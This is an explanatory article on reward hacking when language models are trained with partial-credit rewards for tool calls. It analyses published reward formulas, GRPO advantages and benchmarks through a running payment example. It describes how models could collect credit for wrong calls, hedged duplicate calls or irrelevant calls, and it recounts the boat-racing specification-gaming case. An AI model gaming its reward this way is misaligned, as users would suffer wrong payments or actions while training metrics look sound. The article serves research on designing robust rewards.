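# Reward hacking in partially credited rewards for tool calls

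## How a tool call is scored during training

A tool call is a structured request, written by a language model, to run an external function such as a flight search or a money transfer. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to make better tool calls. The model makes several attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, often has several parts. The program may give credit for valid format, for naming the right tool, and for how many arguments match a stored answer, and it may subtract something for extra calls. A call that is right in some of these respects and wrong in others earns partial credit, even if running it would do something the user never asked for. Reward hacking in this setting means that a model learns to collect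 more credit without getting better at making correct calls.

### What a tool call contains

The model learns about its tools from the prompt, which gives each tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. A tool call names one of those tools and supplies argument names and argument values. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, have the model write each call in JSON, a common text notation for structured data, with one field for the name and one for the parameters:

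`{"name": "send_payment", "parameters": {"recipient": "Ana", "account": "4417", "amount": 50}}`

The shorter notation `send_payment(recipient="Ana", account="4417", amount=50)` contains the same information. Suppose a user has asked an assistant to send 50 euros to Ana at account 4417, and the training data stores this call as the correct one, called the reference call. The assistant also has tools for requesting money and getting weather forecasts. Six possible responses will serve as a running example.

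| Response | What the model writes | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| A | The reference call, exactly | Ana receives 50 euros |
| B | `send_payment` with account "4471" | The money goes to a stranger, or the bank rejects the transfer |
| C | `request_payment` with the reference arguments | Ana receives a demand for 50 euros |
| D | Both payment tools, each with the reference arguments | Ana receives 50 euros and a demand for 50 euros |
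| E | `get_weather(city="Lisbon")` | A forecast comes back and nobody gets paid |
| F | A call that breaks off in the middle of an argument | Nothing runs |

A call's similarity to the reference does not reliably predict its effects. B differs from the reference by two swapped digits and may lose the user's money, while F is useless as text but causes nothing worse than a retry. D is a case of hedged calling, in which the model makes several candidate calls so that one of them matches. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing which model should handle a request, holds that tool calls must be fully correct because a single wrong argument can have consequences. That seems right for account numbers, but less obviously so for a search query, where many wordings would work.

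### From prompt to update

A training step starts with a prompt containing the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the user's latest request. Qian and colleagues split longer conversations into single steps and put the earlier dialogue into the prompt, so that every step has its own reference call. Their training set has about 4,000 such examples. The model then writes several responses to the same prompt. Qian and colleagues use four, and *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) uses sixteen.

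A parser extracts the tool calls from each response. Response F fails here because it contains no complete call. For the other responses, a scoring program pairs the model's calls with the reference calls and compares tool names, argument names and values. Some systems also run the call and record whether it succeeds. The program combines these results into one score per response, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model.

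The algorithm in both of these papers is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It judges each response against the others sampled for the same prompt, which spares developers from training a second model to predict how much reward to expect. If the responses in a group earn rewards r₁ to rₙ, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + η)

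where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

For the group A, B, C and F, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for A and 0.0625 for each of the other three. They average 0.1875, so σ is about 0.433. Ignoring η, A gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations differ in how they calculate σ. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four gives σ = 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs as before.

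Suppose the model is still weak and the group is B, C, E and F. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all four get 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If B instead gets partial credit of 0.6, the rewards are 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. B's advantage is then +1.73, the same as A's was earlier, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The update therefore reinforces a payment to the wrong account as strongly as it earlier reinforced a payment to the correct one.

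Adding an exact call to the group does not necessarily reverse this. With rewards of 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for two others, the advantages are about +1.41 for A, +0.47 for B and −0.94 for each of the others. A gets the stronger push, but B still becomes more likely. B is pushed down only when enough calls score above 0.6 to raise the group's mean past that value. Partial credit can therefore lead the model toward exact calls, but whether it moves beyond partially correct ones depends on what else it samples.

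The training objective then multiplies the advantage by the ratio between the response's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that generated it. To limit the size of each update, the objective stops counting gains once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Abdelaziz and colleagues keep a small penalty, while Qian and colleagues drop it so that the model can adapt more freely to their format and reward. That freedom would presumably also help a model adapt to a flaw in the reward.

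### The parts of a reward

Published rewards for tool calls use a few common components. A format term checks only whether the output has the required structure, so E and A earn the same format credit. A similarity term measures overlap with the reference call in tool names, argument names or values. An execution term depends on the result of running the call, such as whether it returns an error. A final-answer term scores only the model's final answer. A penalty factor subtracts from the reward or scales it down for faults such as too many calls.

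Most systems combine several of these. Qian and colleagues add a format term to a similarity term. Abdelaziz and colleagues use a five-part reward that covers validity and execution, completion of the reference steps in a workable order, tool names, argument values, and surplus calls. They score abstention separately. When the right response is to make no call, the model gets 1 if it makes none and 0 otherwise.

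### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what its designers wanted. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) gives the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course.

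DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal as well as at the end. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. It is safe if the extra rewards are "potential-based", which the boat's targets were not. Roughly, potential-based rewards depend on progress in such a way that an agent gains nothing by going in a circle.

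Partial credit for a tool call, like the boat's targets, rewards getting part of the way. But the boat could collect targets for as long as the game lasted, while in the rewards of Qian and colleagues and of Abdelaziz and colleagues, an exact call that runs without error already earns the maximum, so no wrong call can score higher. A model may still settle below the maximum because a wrong call is easier to find and scores nearly as high. D would also get full marks if the reward were loosely written and the program checked only whether the reference call appears somewhere in the response.

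People use "reward hacking" for several situations that produce the same number in a training log, and much of the disagreement about partial credit comes from confusing them. In one, a model has learned to choose `send_payment` and to copy names and amounts but still garbles long account numbers, so it produces many responses like B. The credit it earns reflects real skill, not exploitation of the reward, and with more training it may produce responses like A instead.

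The scoring program determines whether a wrong call earns reward, so anyone can check this before training begins by running the program on C. The result shows what share of the credit for making a payment goes to a call that requests one instead. A large share is a defect in the reward, or at least a risk, but it doesn't yet show how any model will behave.

Showing that a trained model has learned to seek such reward takes more evidence. Responses like C or D would have to become more common as training proceeds, and more common than under an otherwise identical reward that gives them no credit. It would also help to know that the model could make exact calls, since otherwise responses like C may again reflect real but partial skill.

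A high training reward and a poor test result do not prove reward hacking either. Qian and colleagues compared two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, both trained with reinforcement learning. One had first learned by imitation from 400 worked examples. That version earned higher rewards in training but scored lower on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, at 46.42% against 52.98%. They suspect memorisation and overfitting, which would produce such a gap without the model exploiting the reward.

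### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually test the trained models on separate benchmarks, three of which appear very often in this literature. All three mark a call or a task as right or wrong, with no partial credit, but they compare different things.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used benchmark for tool calls. It tests single and parallel calls in several programming languages, abstention, and longer tasks in which earlier calls change the situation for later ones. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes three generations of BFCL's checks. The first compared the parsed structure of a call with a reference, the second executed the call, and the third compares the state of a simulated service after a series of calls.

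The standard for single-turn items is strict. *UniACE* (2026) contains grading instructions modelled on it, under which any missing call, extra call or mismatched value makes the score 0. Identifiers and whole numbers must match exactly. By that standard, A passes and B to F fail. A would also fail if the model had added a weather lookup.

The multi-turn part has 800 items and is scored differently. A turn passes if the simulated services end up in the same visible state as after the reference calls, and if the model has obtained, on that turn or earlier, every result the reference calls returned. An item passes only if all its turns do. C and D still fail, assuming the service records the demand sent to Ana. A with an added weather lookup now passes because, as Kovalenko and Redchych point out, extra calls aren't penalized when they don't change that state. Half of the items contain a turn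 on which a function or a piece of information is missing and the model ought to ask for it. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scorer skips that turn, so a guess there lowers the score only if it makes a later turn fail.

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides 73 working tools and 314 annotated dialogues containing 753 calls. The dialogues test three levels of ability: calling a tool the model already knows about, finding the right tool before calling it, and planning a chain of such calls. A call counts as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same results. A call with a wrong account number is therefore marked incorrect, but differences in wording that have no effect are ignored.

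τ²-bench moves further from the individual call. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, set a model to work as a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop or a telephone company, in conversation with a customer played by another language model. In the telephone tasks the customer has tools too, and the agent must talk them through steps such as switching off airplane mode. Success there depends only on conditions in the final state, for example whether the phone has service. In the airline and retail tasks, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the agent must leave the database as it should be and also tell the customer everything they needed to know. A better τ²-bench score is good evidence that more conversations ended well, and rather weak evidence about how accurately the model fills in arguments. The simulated customer can spoil a conversation as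 well: Barres and colleagues found errors by the customer in 40% of the retail conversations they checked and 16% of the telephone ones, with critical errors in 12% and 6%.

A strict scorer can still be inaccurate. Liu and Han cite an audit of four tool-calling leaderboards, including BFCL, in which the automatic scorer and human reviewers disagreed 18.5% of the time. *Switchcraft* found that BFCL's structural checker was significantly biased on all the other benchmarks tested.

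## The case for partial credit

In the earlier group of four wrong calls (B, C, E and F), an all-or-nothing reward gave every response 0, so the model learned nothing. Supporters of partial credit think that such groups are common, especially early in training, and that the simplest solution is to give wrong calls higher rewards the closer they are to correct. Qian and colleagues make this argument at the greatest length. Other researchers have reused their reward formula so often that most of the evidence concerns it or a variant.

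### Sparse signals

A tool call is exact only when every part is correct, so the chance of an exact call shrinks with each added part. Suppose a model picks the right tool 70% of the time and gets each of three argument values right 70% of the time, independently. It then writes the exact payment call with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, and a third of groups of four responses contain no exact call. If the user asks for two such payments at once, the probability falls to about 6%, and 79% of groups contain no exact response. Drawing sixteen responses per prompt instead of four lowers that to 39% but requires four times as much sampling.

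Small models do start out this weak. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in Qian and colleagues' experiments scored 16.00% on a basic set of single-turn BFCL items. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.00% on items needing several calls in parallel, and 56.00% after GRPO training with a partial-credit reward. Gao and colleagues did not train a model with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison, and the model may have failed at first mainly because it got the format wrong. Still, it is hard to see how rewarding only exact matches would have got it started.

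Qian and colleagues also note that a maths problem usually has one answer to check, while a tool call has a name, a set of argument names and a set of values. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. The scoring program can detect which argument was wrong, but GRPO receives one number for the whole response, and as Gao and colleagues point out, that number contains no correction for any particular word. Qian and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they write in their conference slides that splitting up the score "pinpoints specific errors". The model can learn that B's account number was the problem only by producing other responses that get it right and score higher. Partial credit is still useful because it ranks the model's attempts.

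Other methods besides partial credit can reduce the number of uninformative groups, in which every response gets the same reward. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) treats these groups as a general problem in training a very large model on several kinds of task. Drawing more responses per prompt cut the rate of such groups by 17%. The team also removed prompts that smaller models already solved consistently and added penalties for length and repetition, after which about 5% of groups still had identical rewards. Partial credit doesn't help with groups that are uninformative because every response is already perfect.

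### The ToolRL formula

The format term in the ToolRL reward (April 2025) is 1 if the response contains the required fields (reasoning, tool calls, a reply to the user) in the right order, and 0 otherwise.

The similarity term, which Qian and colleagues call the correctness reward, compares the model's calls P with the reference calls G in three respects. The first is the overlap in tool names. If N_G and N_P are the sets of tool names in the reference and in the response, then

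r_name = |N_G ∩ N_P| / |N_G ∪ N_P|

which is the number of names the two sets share, divided by the number of different names in both together. It runs from 0 to 1. The second respect is the overlap in argument names. The program calculates the same kind of ratio for each reference call and the model's call paired with it, then adds the ratios up, so r_param runs from 0 to the number of reference calls, |G|. The third, r_value, gives one point for every argument in the reference whose value the model reproduced exactly. An account number with two digits swapped earns no more here than a random one.

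When there are several calls, the program has to decide which of the model's calls to compare with which reference call. It chooses the pairing with the highest total, R_max. The largest total possible is

S_max = 1 + |G| + (number of arguments in all the reference calls)

and the program rescales the result to run from −3 to 3:

R_correct = 6 · R_max / S_max − 3

Adding the format term gives a total between −3 and 4. The payment example has one reference call with three arguments, so S_max = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

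| | Maximum | A (exact) | B (wrong account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Argument names | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Argument values | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| R_max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| R_correct | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Format term | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |

The wrong account number lowers the score by 1.2 points. The deduction for one wrong value shrinks as the number of arguments grows, from 2 points in a call with one argument to half a point in a call with ten. A payment form with ten fields and a wrong account number would therefore score 3.5 out of 4.

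GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the −3 in the formula, and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the overall size of the scale. A negative reward is therefore not a punishment in itself. Only the relative weight of the two terms remains. The similarity term varies over a range of 6 and the format term over a range of 1, so similarity counts six times as much.

The same cancellation also supports the case for partial credit. In a group of one A and three Bs, the rewards are 4, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.8, and the advantages are +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each B, the same as under an all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit changes the update only when no response in the group is exact, or when the group contains calls worse than B as well as better ones. As a model improves and more of its responses are As and Bs, the two kinds of reward produce increasingly similar updates.

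### Training results and the coarse reward

Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples. They took 2,000 from ToolACE, where the model must also decide whether to call a tool, 1,000 from xLAM, where a turn often needs several calls, and 1,000 from a version of Hammer with scrambled tool and argument names, which forces the model to read the descriptions. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion. Each model made 15 passes through the data in batches of 512, which is a little over a hundred updates. More data of the same kind brought no noticeable improvement.

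Reinforcement learning raised overall BFCL accuracy from 19.41% to 46.20% for the 1.5B Qwen model, from 33.04% to 52.98% for the 3B, from 41.97% to 58.38% for the 7B, and from 22.09% to 44.10% for Llama. Imitation training on the same 4,000 examples gave 40.67%, 41.97%, 36.53% and 44.16% respectively, so reinforcement learning did clearly better on the Qwen models and about the same on Llama. The models also got better at answering multi-step questions with a search tool, where only the final answer counted. The 3B model, for example, rose from 52.0% to 60.0%. This is some evidence that the models learned more than how to produce calls that resemble the reference.

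These results don't isolate the effect of partial credit, since a stricter reward might have done as well. To test that, Qian and colleagues replaced the similarity term with three progressively stricter versions and trained again, leaving out the 7B model. The strictest version, which they call coarse, gives credit only if a response's whole set of calls matches the reference exactly.

| Similarity term | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
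|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Tool names and argument names must match exactly; values still earn separate credit | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| All of a call's arguments must match exactly | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| Coarse: everything must match exactly | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

The drop in scores under the coarse reward is the best direct evidence for partial credit. The 1.5B model lost 9.48 points and Llama lost 8.15, but Qwen 3B lost only 1.58, so size alone does not explain the benefit. Perhaps a model benefits less from partial credit if it already makes a fair number of exact calls. Qwen 3B was the strongest of the three before training, which is consistent with this explanation, but three models are too few to confirm it.

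B has the right tool name and argument names, so it scores 2.8 under both the original reward and the second row's. Yet in all three models, more than half of the total loss between the top and bottom rows had already occurred by the second row. Most of the benefit of partial credit therefore came from crediting partly correct sets of names, as when a model calls one of two required tools or leaves out an argument. Less of it came from crediting calls like B, which have everything right except a value.

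Qian and colleagues also show that reward rises more slowly during training as the scoring gets coarser, and they take this as a sign that strict rewards are too sparse. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because each curve plots a different reward, and the same calls score lower under a stricter one.

### Accuracy and gaming

BFCL gives no partial credit, so a model that had settled for calls like B would do badly on it. The gains in overall accuracy are therefore evidence against the simplest worry about partial credit, that it teaches models to settle for nearly correct calls. Even if the models were exploiting the reward, they made many more exact calls than before.

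The accuracy figures don't distinguish between kinds of failure. Two models can both score 50% when one fails by writing calls that don't parse and the other by sending money to the wrong account. Partial credit could increase the number of exact calls while also turning harmless failures into plausible wrong calls, and overall accuracy would reflect only the increase. Detecting the change in failures would require counting wrong calls by type under each reward. The original and coarse rewards are the right pair to compare, but Qian and colleagues report only benchmark scores for them.

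An overall score also mixes abilities that the reward may affect differently. On the basic single-turn items, the 1.5B model scored 77.96% with the original reward and 76.44% with the coarse one. Its large overall loss came mostly from "live" items, which involve tools contributed by users (60.73% against 41.27%), and from recognizing when no tool fits. Llama's score on the basic items fell from 74.38% to 52.00%. Partial credit therefore helped Llama write basic calls but hardly affected the 1.5B model's ability to do so.

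### Weights and schedules

Supporters know that a model might earn the easy part of an additive reward and neglect the rest, so they usually give correctness more weight than format. Qian and colleagues cite this weighting as a defence against reward hacking. They tested it by shrinking the similarity term's range to between −1 and 1, so that its maximum equalled the format term's. They also tried two schedules that changed the terms during training. The two-stage schedule kept the two maximums equal for the first 30 updates, by which time format scores had usually risen sharply, and then restored the similarity term to its full range and halved the format term. The gradual schedule started both terms with a range of −2 to 2 and moved them smoothly to −1 to 1 for format and −3 to 3 for similarity.

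| Reward | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Equal maximums | 39.47 | 51.76 | 42.47 |
| Two-stage | 38.85 | 50.66 | 41.33 |
| Gradual | 45.71 | 53.81 | 46.85 |
| Original plus length reward | 33.23 | 48.89 | 44.98 |
| Original plus length reward with a rising target | 28.51 | 48.24 | 43.15 |

Giving format and correctness equal maximum rewards lowered accuracy in all three models, by 6.73 points in the smallest. Qian and colleagues conclude that correctness should outweigh format and that the balance should shift gradually. The first conclusion fits badly with the results of their gradual schedule. Under GRPO, only the ratio between the two reward ranges matters. The ratio of correctness to format is six in the original reward and two with equal maximums. In the gradual schedule, as printed, it starts at one and ends at three. Format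 therefore has more relative weight for the first two-thirds of training than it does with equal maximums, yet the gradual schedule did far better. Smoothness doesn't explain the difference either, because the weights in the equal-maximum version never change.

Chance may explain part of it. Qian and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread across runs. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) later trained the 1.5B model five times with the original reward and nearly the same settings. Their runs averaged 30.18% overall on BFCL, compared with the 46.20% that Qian and colleagues reported. The gap probably reflects some difference in setup as well as chance, but it is larger than almost any effect in the table.

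In these experiments, the length reward is the clearest evidence that additive terms can do harm. It was meant to improve tool calls by encouraging more reasoning, and it added up to 1 point in proportion to the reasoning's length, with full credit at 512 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The models wrote more and earned more of the length reward, but both Qwen models became less accurate. Raising the target during training didn't help. Llama improved slightly with the fixed target.

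Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, use a schedule of their own. Their reward is

R = ⅓ · (w_fmt · R_fmt + w_corr · R_corr + R_len)

where R_fmt is 0 or 1 and R_len is a score for staying close to a target length. Half of R_corr depends on choosing the right tool, and the other half on how many tokens the argument values share with the reference. During training the format weight falls from 3 to 2 while the correctness weight rises from 2 to 3, so the maximum is always 2. If the account number counts as a single token, B has an R_corr of 0.83. With full marks for length it earns 1.89 at the start of training and 1.83 at the end, while A earns 2 throughout. The schedule does widen the gap, but B still collects more than 90% of the maximum.

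The system relies more on a stricter rule, which counts any response with an R_corr below 1 as an error, however much reward it has earned. A second model, which has seen the reference call, writes a realistic error message for the response. The model in training then sees its failed call and the message, and makes several new attempts. B would thus earn its partial credit and also give the model practice in correcting a wrong account number. On BFCL's multi-turn items, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 42.75% with plain GRPO and 46.75% with Zhang and colleagues' method. A version with one fixed error message for all failures scored 44.00%. These gains reflect the practice in recovering from errors. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their changing weights with constant ones, so the effect of the schedule is unknown.

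### Strictness that rises during training

Another approach changes the standard itself, so that partial credit is available early and disappears later. Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Zero*, blend a lenient score with a strict one. For the lenient score, the program splits both calls into tokens at brackets, commas, quotation marks and similar characters, and computes the share of the reference's tokens that also appear in the response, minus 0.5. The strict score is 1 if the parsed call matches the reference and 0 if not, with a deduction of 0.3 for each wrong value and a bonus of 0.3 for correct use of several tools together. The blend at training step t is

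R_tool = σ · strict + (1 − σ) · lenient, with σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − m)))

Here m is the step at which the two scores have equal weight, and κ sets how abrupt the change is. In the main experiments m was 25 and κ was 0.1, so the strict score's weight was about 8% at the start, 50% at step 25 and 92% at step 50.

The reference payment call splits into seven tokens, and B shares six of them. B's lenient score is 6/7 − 0.5, or 0.36, and its strict score is −0.3. Its blended reward falls from 0.31 at the start to −0.25 by step 50, while A's rises from 0.54 to 0.96. This shift toward the strict score is a much stronger safeguard than a change of weights, because B eventually gets no credit.

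Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of the progressive reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model scored 59.96% overall on BFCL with plain GRPO and 62.54% with the progressive reward. Their other additions raised the score to 65.22%. They compared this with 58.38% for the 7B ToolRL model, but the comparison is weak evidence about the rewards because Tool Zero had a training set more than twenty times as large and started from a base model without prior instruction training.

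Their test of the switching point is more informative. Of the four values they tried for m (0, 25, 50 and 100), 25 gave the best accuracy. With m at 0, the strict score already has half the weight at the first step, so the result suggests that a short lenient phase helps. Midpoints of 50 or more lowered accuracy, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that too long a lenient phase may induce reward hacking and overfitting to superficial cues. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from benchmark accuracy. A longer lenient phase also leaves the model less time to learn from the strict score, which alone could explain the decline.

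### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and alter how GRPO uses it. GRPO adds the parts of the reward together before computing the advantage, so different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantages. Suppose a group contains two responses, each of which can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (Liu and colleagues divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation). If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2 but the advantages are the same, so the training signal doesn't distinguish getting one thing right from getting both right.

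Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, computes an advantage for each reward separately and adds the advantages. In the second case each reward contributes 0.71, so the better response gets +1.41 and the worse one −1.41. Normalizing across the batch then keeps the summed advantages from growing as designers add rewards. Some ties remain, because the two advantages cancel when one reward goes to exactly the responses that miss the other. This happens in one of the examples of a difference that they say GDPO preserves.

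They tested it on the ToolRL reward and data. For the 1.5B model, average BFCL accuracy rose from 30.18% to 32.81%, and the share of correctly formatted responses rose from 76.33% to 80.66%. For the 3B model, accuracy rose from 39.20% to 40.87% and correct format from 81.64% to 82.23%. These gains are modest, but they ran each setting five times. When they instead just left out the division by the standard deviation, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 29.26%, and none of its responses had the correct format.

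GDPO is limited as a guard against gaming because it separates the format term from the similarity term but still adds the scores for tool names, argument names and values together within the similarity term. When every response in a group is well formed, the format term contributes nothing, and B compares with A as it does under GRPO. GDPO also removes the extra weight on correctness, since normalizing each term separately eliminates the six-to-one ratio between them. Accuracy still went up, which is another reason to doubt that this ratio is what matters.

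Liu and colleagues tested weights directly on a mathematics task, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit. Their model improved on the easier length reward first, and correctness dipped. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers, a form of gating, worked more reliably. Format and correctness conflict less in tool calling than brevity and correctness do in hard mathematics, so the result may not carry over in full. In two tool-calling experiments, the format reward stayed low while the similarity reward rose. These were Liu and colleagues' runs without the standard deviation and a version of Gao and colleagues' system without continued imitation training. Weights alone evidently don't determine which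 part of an additive reward a model will optimize.

### How far the formula has spread

The largest known use of the formula is in CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters from the online retailer Shopee. *Each Prompt Matters* reproduces the ToolRL reward term for term, including the scale from −3 to 3. The team applied it in the second phase of reinforcement learning, alongside rewards for e-commerce tasks and question answering. The model improved on the company's previous one on BFCL's multi-turn items (12.00% to 19.50%) and live items (73.20% to 79.57%), and did slightly worse on the basic items (86.46% to 83.73%). The case shows that developers find the formula practical at that scale. It is not evidence that partial credit worked better there than the alternatives, because the team also changed the model's reasoning, its other rewards and the training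 algorithm, and did not test the tool reward separately. The ablation that favoured partial credit used models about a hundredth of the size or smaller.

Researchers were still building on the formula in late 2026. Gao and colleagues use the ToolRL data and a checker that adds a format score to a score for matching tool names, argument names and values. Whenever a response scores below 3.99, a larger model guides the smaller one word by word. That threshold makes sense if the maximum is 4, as in the original formula. Every imperfect call, including B at 2.8, would then trigger guidance. Like Zhang and colleagues, Gao's team therefore keeps partial credit in the reward but intervenes unless the call is exact.

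The threshold also provides rare data on how often a model trained this way falls short of full marks. Early in training, 84.1% of responses scored below it, and 55.7% still did at the end. Gao and colleagues also compared the finished 0.5B model with one trained without the larger model's live guidance. The guided model solved 178 BFCL items that the other failed, and 157 of those failures involved the arguments.

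## How a wrong call can earn reward

Critics of partial credit calculate what a wrong tool call would earn under published reward formulas, and some of the scores are hard to defend. They did not observe these scores in trained models.

### The payment example under ToolRL

Qian and colleagues' reward gives the payment call up to five similarity points, which the program rescales before adding the format credit.

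| Response | Name | Argument names | Values | Total, printed formula | Total, same-name calls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B (wrong account) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| C (wrong tool) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | −2 |
| D (both tools) | ½ | 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| E (weather call) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| F (broken off) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

C loses only the point for the tool name, so demanding money from Ana scores the same as paying the wrong account. D names two tools, one of them right, which earns half a point. Its correct call earns all the remaining credit. F gets no format credit because it stops before the closing tag. The format term checks only the tags, so the same broken call would earn −2 if it were followed by a closing tag.

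The two totals for C differ because the formula, as printed, doesn't prevent the program from pairing the reference call with a call to a different tool and comparing their arguments. Liu and colleagues, *Each Prompt Matters* and Gao and colleagues all reprint it without a condition on the tool's name. But Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSample*, say they keep the ToolRL definitions, and they score argument names "on the premise that the tool name is correct". Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train on the ToolRL data and describe a program that takes each reference call in turn and pairs it with whichever unmatched call to the same tool has the best arguments.

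These accounts make it likely that the released ToolRL program also compares only calls with the same name. They don't prove it, since Liang and colleagues describe their own reward and Feng and colleagues changed parts of the original. Running C through the released program would settle the question, because C must score either 2.8 or −2. If it scores −2, the ToolRL models improved under a reward that never gave credit for arguments on the wrong tool, and criticism of the printed formula does not apply to the training runs.

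### Credit for format alone

Suppose a prompt is so hard that three of the model's four responses are irrelevant calls like E and the fourth is a broken call like F. The rewards are −2, −2, −2 and −3, with a mean of −2.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each irrelevant call gets an advantage of +0.58, and the broken one gets −1.73. The update therefore makes the model more likely to make irrelevant calls, such as getting a weather forecast when the user requests a payment.

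Reinforcing some wrong calls is an acceptable tradeoff while the model can't yet write a call that parses. It is harder to justify later, when the model mostly knows the format and an occasional formatting error is enough to make the other wrong calls in the group look good by comparison.

Shrinking the format term does not help in such a group. *MATCH* (2026), which proposes a stricter reward for tool calls, multiplies the format term by a small constant so that correctness stays the main signal. But when the responses differ only in format, the standard deviation shrinks by the same constant, so E still gets +0.58. A small format term helps only when the responses also differ in correctness.

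The same thing happens under a reward with a much stricter format check. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trains very small models and requires valid JSON, a tool that exists, and no arguments that the tool doesn't accept. A response that breaks these rules gets −1, and a valid call with nothing right gets 0. The training method samples eight responses per prompt and discards groups whose mean reward is exactly 0 or 1. If a group has seven weather calls that score 0 and one broken call, its mean is −0.125, so the group is kept and each weather call gets an advantage of +0.38.

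ToolRL's format term can also make a pointless call score higher than a harmless question. The reference determines which fields a response must contain. If the reference is a tool call and the model instead asks the user for Ana's account number, the response lacks a required field and earns −3, one point less than the weather call. This may contribute to the over-calling that Qian and colleagues measured in some of their models.

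Liang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each reward and blended the policies when generating text. In one example, a user wanted two tickets for a film. The model called the purchase tool when most of the weight was on correctness, but when most of it was on format, the model called a tool for looking up showtimes and gave it arguments it did not take. This is a single chosen example, and the model made the same kind of mistake when most of the weight was on the length of its reasoning, so format credit may not be the specific cause.

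### Arguments attached to the wrong tool

*MATCH* uses the term credit leakage for rewards like the one C earns by the printed formula, and remedies it by checking arguments only after the tool name has matched. A well-formed call with nothing right earns −2 and an exact call earns 4, so C's 2.8 is 80% of the way from −2 to 4. With ten arguments instead of three, C would get 92% of the way, because the arguments would be worth more while the tool name would still be worth one point.

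Tools that take the same arguments are often the ones a user would least want the model to confuse. Sending and requesting a payment both need a person, an account and an amount. Creating and deleting a calendar entry may both need a title and a date. A model that has learned to copy details from the conversation can earn most of the reward in these cases without learning which tool the user wants.

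*Tool-R0* (2026), in which a model generates its own training tasks, describes a reward with the same property. For each matched pair of calls, the reward adds weighted scores for the tool name, the argument names and the values. The tool-name score can be 0 while the other two are positive, so C loses only the tool-name portion. The schema reward in Fireworks AI's *Function Calling Evaluation*, a guide to a software kit for scoring models, also combines a tool-name match with a score for argument names. If it combines them as a plain weighted sum, as the guide suggests, C still earns the full argument-name portion.

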